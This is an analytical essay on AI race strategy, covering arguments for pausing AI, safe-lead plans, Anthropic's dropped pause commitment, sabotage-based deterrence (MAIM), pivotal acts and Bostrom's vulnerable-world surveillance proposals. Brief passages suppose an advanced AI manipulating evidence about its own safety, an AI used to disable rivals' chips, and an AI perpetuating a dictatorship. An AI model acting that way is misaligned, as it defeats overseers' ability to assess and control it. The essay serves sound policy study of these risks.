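The result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worthwhile if 9 − 20*p* > 0, or *p* < 45%. If a rival is already building, building too is worthwhile if −1 − 10*p* > −10, or *p* < 90%. Grace admitted that her numbers were made up and that extinction is far worse than they imply. Counting extinction as a loss of 100 units lowers the first threshold to about 8% but leaves the second at 90%, because the rival has already created the danger and, in the model, a second builder adds nothing to it. In practice,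 a second builder probably would add to the danger by leaving both sides less time for safety work.

So the argument supports mutual restraint much more strongly than it supports one country stopping alone. It also shows why governments need to agree about the size of the risk. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, a government that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what its rival does, while one that puts it at 20% will hold back if its rival does.

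In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and safety research helps the other side half as much as the side that does it. If unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed, your best choice is to put everything into safety. You are then certain to lose the race, but the winner is halfway to being safe. Grace didn't treat this as a general rule, because other plausible numbers give other answers. The argument also fails if the rival ignores your safety research, as the imaginary opponent in her essay points out.

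She had a simpler answer to people who say that the United States would slow down if China did. If they are right, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept, so somebody should be trying to explain this to people in China. In the interview she made the bolder suggestion that if the United States slowed down on its own, China might take such a real sacrifice as proof that the Americans were genuinely afraid. The 90% threshold shows how risky this would be if China drew a different conclusion.

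### Would five people be enough?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked what makes a pause so difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run AI companies, and all have warned that AI could be a huge danger to humanity. She suggested that if they met and decided they wanted to pause together, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. Those people would include the leader of China, and she asked why he should be beyond reach. He might refuse to talk to them, or they might have nothing he wanted, but she thought people should find out before calling the problem impossible.

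Coordination is easier in a small group, because five people can meet in one room and each can promise to stop if the other four do. But the nuclear arms race also had very few people at the top, and it lasted for decades. If everyone must agree, any one person can block the agreement, so even a group of five can run into the holdouts that worried Bostrom.

The company heads are also less free than the argument implies. Their investors expect a return, their best researchers could leave for a company that hasn't paused, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on. Grace's five don't include the president of the United States, whose government could overrule any promise the American companies made to China. Other developers would keep working. Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

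Five people could therefore begin a pause, but they would soon need governments to extend it to everyone else. Grace is still right that if the people best placed to arrange an agreement have hardly tried, the lack of one is weak evidence that it is impossible. She doubted that these four were trying their best.

### What slowing down might cost

A slowdown could also make things worse. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave two general reasons against trying to slow AI, and Grace has answered similar objections.

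Shah expected such efforts to mainly constrain the developers who care most about safety. If the public demands limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, for example, the limits might apply to companies with safety teams but miss those that dismiss the idea and say they are only making powerful tools. The blogger Scott Alexander had raised a similar worry that a campaign by people in the United States would mostly slow the United States.

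Grace replied that careful developers are of little use if they don't know how to make their systems safe. If any superintelligence built with current methods would turn on its makers, their good intentions would hardly matter. She also doubted the plan for a careful company to build a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. She told Hear This Idea that a company on the verge of enormous power might not stop at the right moment, or for long, and that a six-month pause agreed in advance could easily last longer than the company's own.

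This reply is strong if nobody is close to solving alignment. It is weaker if the methods already exist and some developers apply them more carefully than others, because then it matters a lot who is ahead. Shah's objection also challenges another of Grace's claims, that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down. Clumsy rules may well slow the field as a whole, but somebody has to understand AI fairly well to make sure the rules don't favour the most reckless company. A limit on the compute a developer uses, whatever it calls its product, would at least avoid the problem in Shah's example.

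Shah's other general objection concerns an overhang, a stock of unused compute or better methods that builds up while developers hold back. When they resume, they can use it all at once, and AI may improve in a sudden jump.

Suppose the compute available for the largest training run doubles every year, and developers stop training larger systems for three years while chipmakers carry on. The first system after the pause can use eight times as much compute as the last one before it. If a dangerous system needs four times as much as that earlier system, the pause delays its arrival from year two to year three. If it needs sixteen times as much, it arrives in year four with or without the pause, and researchers have lost the chance to study the systems that would have come in between.

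Grace accepted that a pause of this kind could be harmful. She said in the interview that if hardware drives progress, a company that declines to build its next model may only delay the public's awareness of that progress. One remedy is to limit chip production or sales as well, which was already on her list in 2022. The example also exaggerates the problem, because companies buy chips largely to train and sell new AI, and would buy fewer if they couldn't.

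Others have taken the overhang as a reason to push AI forward now. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that holding back one training method would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make progress faster later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, replied that early gains compound, so a small push today could bring the first lethal system forward by much more. If every alignment researcher excused a small push in the same way, the pushes would soon add up. An overhang is a good reason to include chips in a pause, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone should speed up.

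A pause might also come too early. Safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so a year of delay may be worth more later. Grace called this objection plausible and didn't claim to have settled it. It was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because researchers now have far more capable systems to study.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expected that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail, because nearly everyone likes new technology, and would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace disagreed that caution betrays AI researchers, since most of them don't want to destroy the world either, and in surveys the median researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. She added that if campaigning would damage the safety community's good relations with AI companies, someone outside that community could campaign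 instead.

Grace's interviewers asked whether an early pause might use up trust needed later, especially if nothing terrible happened in the meantime. Grace replied that political goodwill is more like a bet than a fixed budget. If people slow AI down and later events show they were right to worry, they will have more influence next time and will know that slowing AI is possible. She thought they would probably win the bet, because AI would probably keep looking frightening.

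This bet is risky because a successful pause can hide the evidence that it was needed. If developers stop in time, no disaster happens, and sceptics can say there was never any danger. The bet is safer if researchers can demonstrate the danger in tests before a disaster happens.

Shah's remaining reason was personal. He had limited time and thought he could do more good working on alignment than trying to prevent people from building advanced AI. That is a sensible way for someone with his skills to choose a job, and Grace's argument doesn't require every alignment researcher to become a campaigner. But if everyone in the field reasons as he did, nobody will find out whether a slowdown was possible.

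## The case for a safe lead or deterrence instead of agreement

Some people doubt that states will agree in time but don't want to rely only on technical research. One group wants a careful developer to reach the most dangerous stage of AI first, with enough of a lead to slow down and make its systems safe. Another wants rival states to threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. Neither plan starts with a treaty, but both need some cooperation.

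### Staying ahead and spending the lead

The AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning for seeking a safe lead. It says that if one company paused to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025).

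The plan looks best if safety work becomes much more productive near the end, when researchers would have the most advanced systems to study and those systems could do much of the research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a two-month pause would be worth twenty months of work at today's pace. But the researchers would be relying on systems they hadn't yet shown to be safe. Anthropic itself warns that AI might by then produce much of the evidence about its own safety, and might be able to manipulate that evidence.

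How much time is there to spend? Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thought in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart. The best Chinese models are still some months behind. The leading American companies are closer to one another than that, and often release comparable models within weeks. (Public releases are an imperfect guide, because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves.)

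Using a lead over China to work on safety avoids the need for a treaty, but it still takes coordination among American companies, because the lead belongs more to the country than to any one company. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and a careful American company is three weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. On its own, the company can spend three weeks on safety before it loses first place. To use the full six months, all the leading American companies would have to slow down together, which would probably take a law.

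A lead also disappears if a rival steals the leading model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rival then catches up at once, although China might have too few chips to make full use of the weights. In its announcement of the 2026 policy, Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

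Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a country trying to stay ahead might be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. They add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and copy what works. If he is right, China would also slow down if American companies did, at least for a while, and the fear of being overtaken would be a weaker reason to hurry.

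### Using the lead to stop everyone else

A lead runs out, and other developers are then free to build something dangerous. The extreme form of the plan deals with this through a "pivotal act", in which the leader uses its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offered it to show roughly how much power such an act would take, not as a plan. A pivotal act requires less of the AI than his original Friendly AI did, since the system only has to do one job safely rather than look after humanity's future.

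A pivotal act would still be very difficult. The developer would have to trust an AI powerful enough to overcome every government's defences, before anyone has solved alignment in general. The developer would also be attacking nuclear powers. James Fearon, another political scientist in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) wouldn't let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The target could hide its submarines and mobile launchers, or smuggle in bombs that no missile defence would stop. A government that saw a pivotal act coming could therefore threaten nuclear war to prevent it.

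The act might succeed if it came as a complete surprise. But if a group were known to be planning it, every other state would have a reason to spy on the group, attack it or build the AI first, which makes the race worse well before the AI exists.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

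Part of the original plan had worked. Anthropic built stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

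Anthropic's two further reasons were that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might find it impossible to provide the safeguards for later levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

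The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise already had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

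Many outsiders were more critical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a costly and believable warning, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, partly because the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

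The change weakens the safe-lead plan, which helps only if the leader slows down. With rivals only weeks behind, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, so it has promised little that would make it much slower than they are. It did promise to follow its stricter recommendations when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. If those developers made matching promises and could check on one another, they would have the beginnings of an agreement.

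### How threatened sabotage is supposed to work

A country with a growing lead also has to consider how its rivals might respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a four-step plan on that response. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still retaliate.

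1. A state makes a bid for dominance. The likeliest way is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
2. A rival notices and finds both possible outcomes intolerable. If the state keeps control of its AI, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rival sabotages the project. It starts with covert interference and, if that fails, moves up to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on other targets.
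4. The first state expects all this, so it decides not to make the bid, or negotiates.

Under nuclear deterrence a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before the rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The target doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing it is the deterrent.

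Each side has to know when the other is close to fully automated research, and to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers. It needs cyberweapons and other means of sabotage ready, and it has to tell its rival what would provoke it to use them. It also has to leave its own projects open to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that supporters of MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their projects and don't need missiles to stop them. This conflicts with the safe-lead plan, which needs the best security available.

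### Is losing the project enough of a threat?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking pays only if

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

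If π is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, winning must be worth more than 910, so almost nobody would try. In the same model, deterrence fails in an AI race because nobody can retaliate once the winner has AGI.

MAIM moves the threat to an earlier stage, when rivals can still act. We can reuse the formula by letting π be the chance that a project survives sabotage and *I* the cost of the project. If the saboteurs destroy only the project, *D* is 0. With π still at 10%, a state will race if dominance is worth more than ten times the project's cost. Leaders who think their country's survival is at stake could easily value it that highly. To deter them, the rival has to raise *D* by threatening things other than the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

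RAND researchers made the same objection without the algebra. They argued that a state that stops its own project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

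### Unclear lines and hidden projects

A threat also needs a red line, a point at which the other side knows it will be attacked. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that fully automated research is a poor red line because it comes so late, perhaps too late for anyone to respond. Developers also approach it gradually, so a state could advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify a war. Anthropic's experience strengthens the objection. Its staff have unrestricted access to their own models and still couldn't tell whether some had passed a threshold, which would be much harder for a foreign intelligence service to judge.

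Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But a vague threat works best when the other side can easily stay well short of anything that might trigger it. No government needs to attack the American grid, whereas AI companies move towards automated research in the course of their ordinary business.

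States could raise false alarms or miss real threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, or a project spread over many sites. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. More spying would help, but the same spies could steal the technology, and each side would have trouble telling whether the other's spies had come to monitor or to steal.

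Even a well-aimed attack might only cause a delay. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that today's projects are fragile, with enormous data centers, lax security and a supply of chips that states could block for months or years. Sabotage could therefore delay these projects somewhat, but that is much less than assured malfunction.

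### The risk of war

Deterrence becomes more dangerous if developers protect themselves well against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia.

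Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would work, with China as the attacker. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as intended. His numbers also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures rest on one person's guesses. Still, anyone who thinks MAIM has a good chance of working should also consider how likely the second outcome is.

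Hendrycks and Khoja say that their critics are really objecting to the AI race, since frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. Much of this is true. The likelihood of sabotage depends heavily on whether leaders believe that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it couldn't, leaders have less reason to attack a rival's data centers, but Mueller points out that their beliefs matter more than the truth.

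Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect those projects so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. These proposals would probably make war less likely, but they don't aim to slow AI development. If the main danger is losing control of AI, they give developers no extra time to solve that problem.

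### Deterrence as a route to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja write that the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement, so they don't offer threats as a permanent substitute for agreement. They think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could both detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage gives them a way to stop violations. Delaney adds that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also limit its own work in exchange for an American slowdown.

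Deterrence is hard to start because, as MIRI points out, a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the threshold for action much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see more easily. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in TIME in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium first, with members willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, much as Bostrom had accepted force as a last resort. Under either proposal, governments would have to defend the threshold before any particular project looked dangerous, and go without some of AI's benefits in the meantime.

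## The case for strong global governance, and the fear of tyranny

An alliance that destroys forbidden data centers is enforcing rules on states that never agreed to them. Bostrom concluded in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if humanity keeps inventing things, a general ability to survive dangerous inventions would require extremely effective policing inside every country and an authority that could make states cooperate. Other writers fear that such a powerful authority would be worse than most of the dangers it guarded against.

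### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck. It can't put a ball back after drawing it.

His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough instead. A government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could never collect every battery and window. Sooner or later somebody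 would destroy a city, and hundreds of others might do the same without coordinating.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
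- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis covers much more than existential risk. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

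He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
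| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming of 15–20°C | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| Type-0 | People go ahead with a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Caution by everyone able to use it |

Experts sometimes miss hidden dangers. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the reaction. Nine years earlier, the Manhattan Project had relied on another calculation, which proved correct, that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

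Bostrom uses Type-0 only for accidents that would have happened even if everyone had been well coordinated. If people knowingly take a risk because they fear a rival, as in his example of a race to superintelligence, he counts the problem as Type-2a. On this classification, the main problem in an AI race is the incentives of a few powerful actors, and dealing with those doesn't require surveillance of the whole population.

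### Why restraint and better motives fall short

Bostrom first considers whether people could avoid the danger by limiting technology. Stopping all technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe itself. Giving up particular technologies makes more sense. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making the bomb easier to build. Differential technological development can also delay the danger, but it won't solve the problem permanently if defence remains much harder than attack.

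Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from weapons that anyone can use. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people willing to use such weapons, might reduce this risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to use a weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between 1 and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Devastation is then certain. If only 5,000 are willing, the chance is still (log₁₀ 5,000)/4, or about 92%.

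Greater altruism wouldn't help much with Type-2b problems either. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. Making people twice as hard to tempt would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

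Motives matter more when only a few states can do the damage. Two nuclear rivals would be much less likely to strike first if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be difficult, though easier than reforming nearly every potential mass murderer. This modestly supports diplomacy on AI, where the number of leading states is also small.

### Watching everyone

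Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone.

He calculated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the monitoring would plausibly save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

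Surveillance can't restrain the governments that operate it. Bostrom notes that stronger domestic control may have made wars worse, because it helped states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He therefore adds global governance strong enough to solve the most serious conflicts between states. A global institution could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. If one malicious release of a virus could kill billions, the institution could also make reluctant states monitor their citizens, including states whose constitutions protect privacy.

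Governments might not have time to build the surveillance system after a black ball appears. The superpowers agreed throughout the Cold War that nuclear war was a danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. If anyone could copy a weapon from the internet, governments might have only hours or days to act. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving it largely unused. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which designers might reduce by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system.

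He did not conclude that the world should do all this. He wrote that the paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he said almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thought people already knew them well. He argued that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason roughly matches the probability of the hypothesis. Even if the reason is good, the reasons against could outweigh it.

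### Could agreements control competition without a world state?

Bostrom's older argument for a central authority doesn't depend on a black ball. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) warned that competition can push a population towards traits that nobody values, and that this may be impossible to prevent in a world of many independent powers. A singleton could prevent it by changing which traits succeed. The singleton could be a government, but it could also be a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, or an AI that maintains a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed.

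In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of farming to show how competition can shape the way people live, whatever they would have chosen. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. In future, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve much faster. Bostrom has raised the extreme case in which they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

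Assadi thinks that a world government could stop such competition, but that strong agreements between independent states could too, as could defences so good that a community could ignore its rivals. People sometimes manage a shared resource without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day, and enforced these rules themselves.

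New technology might help states do something similar. For example, they could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But technology can also help cheats. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would seem to work properly in a nuclear inspection but secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it.

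Assadi also gives a lower bound on the chance that competition will decide humanity's future:

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. If the three probabilities are 70%, 60% and 50%, the lower bound is 21%. Raising the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 60% reduces the bound to 14%, without making a world government any more likely. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might fail to control competition. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

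His problem is also much harder than the one a halt on AI would have to solve. An arrangement that protects human values from competition has to last as long as competition could resume, and he notes that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. A halt might need to last only years or decades. Someone could reasonably doubt that treaties can control evolution forever and still think they could give researchers enough time to make AI safe.

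### Why a world tyranny might last

The best-known argument against uniting the world to reduce existential risk is *The totalitarian threat* by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), published in the same collection as Yudkowsky's strategy for AI. Totalitarian governments have done enormous harm, but the main ones didn't last very long. Caplan asked whether their short duration was inevitable or just lucky.

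His answer, summarised on Econlib (2005), is that these regimes have trouble with succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. The safest way to ensure this is to shield them from foreign influences, but a country that does so falls behind freer rivals.

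The future leaders of a totalitarian world government would never see a better way of life abroad. With no rival states to fall behind, the government could also let science and the economy stagnate. Caplan thought stagnation might even make it more stable, because "Avoid all change" is easier for officials to follow than a rule that requires them to work out which changes threaten the regime.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating one, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He added that he had never lost sleep over it.

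*Stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk below 1% over about the next century. This is consistent with Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years, which is about 0.5% per century if the risk is constant. Both estimates are guesses, and neither shows how much a world government would add to the risk, which is the figure we would need to decide whether to create one.

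AI strengthens Caplan's argument. As 80,000 Hours points out, a dictator could put an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system and have it pursue the same goals after the dictator's death, so the regime would not need a human successor.

Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes disasters that humanity could recover from, so a world government might prevent some of those while making a permanent catastrophe more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it lowered the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 5% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.5% to 2%. If one in ten of the disasters it prevented would have been permanent, it would lower the risk of permanent catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points by preventing devastation, but raise it by 1.5 points through tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might still accept that trade,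 but the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't establish that a world government would reduce *existential* risk.

Bad governments also face outside pressure that a world government would escape. Bostrom himself listed several forms in 2005, including competition, intervention, emigration and the example of better societies. FEE, a free-market foundation, cites Spain and Portugal, whose move to democracy probably helped inspire its spread in Latin America. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to, and expects voters to know even less about its policies than about national ones.

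A federal constitution might preserve some of this diversity, and Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately keep different kinds of societies within it. FEE replies that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal, since people would be most willing to create a powerful world authority during an emergency, when they would be least careful about limiting it.

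### Open progress and specific protections

Another group of critics thinks freedom protects people from dangerous technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous inventions have antidotes, and that a free society with many inventors is likely to find them. Faster progress could then shorten how long people are exposed. If a weapon would arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, doubling the pace of all research would bring them in five and ten years, cutting the gap from ten years to five.

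This works only if civilisation can survive the gap. Five years would be far too long in Bostrom's glass-and-battery world, and he doubts that a defence against nuclear explosions is possible. Governments and courts also may not speed up along with research. The argument is more convincing for diseases, where researchers already know a good deal about vaccines and protective equipment.

The essay is stronger on the incentives of a global surveillance state. Such a state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might create rival centres of power, and develop dangerous weapons for itself. A government may also choose not to solve a problem it could solve. Many governments could reduce pollution within their borders but subsidise fossil fuels instead. Bostrom called the solution to a nuclear first-strike problem trivial under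 effective global governance, but that assumes the people in charge would want to solve it.

The essay also argues that cheap, effective vaccines or better protective equipment could deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. One reader replied that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends, and that he would agree there are many possible solutions. Bostrom's own list of practical steps is fairly modest and includes background checks in some laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

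Bostrom cautions that each of these measures protects against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily, whereas general surveillance might also stop an attack that nobody had foreseen. This advantage is largest for dangers that nobody can yet describe. Experts have worried about engineered pandemics and advanced AI for decades, so there is a good case for trying specific protections against them first.

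### Which agreements do these objections affect?

Caplan's argument is about an authority with no rivals, which most proposals for international coordination would not create. A hotline or a shared safety standard leaves every government in place. A treaty limiting the largest AI data centers would restrict a small number of companies and government projects. Inspectors would need access to certain buildings, but nobody would have to wear a camera. People could still emigrate, countries could still compete in nearly everything else, and dictatorships would still have freer neighbours.

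The danger is that such a treaty might have to expand. Suppose it bans training runs that need 100,000 advanced chips, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, the same run would need only about 100 chips. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary offices, and eventually perhaps people's homes. AI would then be a Type-1 problem, for which Bostrom thought mass surveillance might be necessary.

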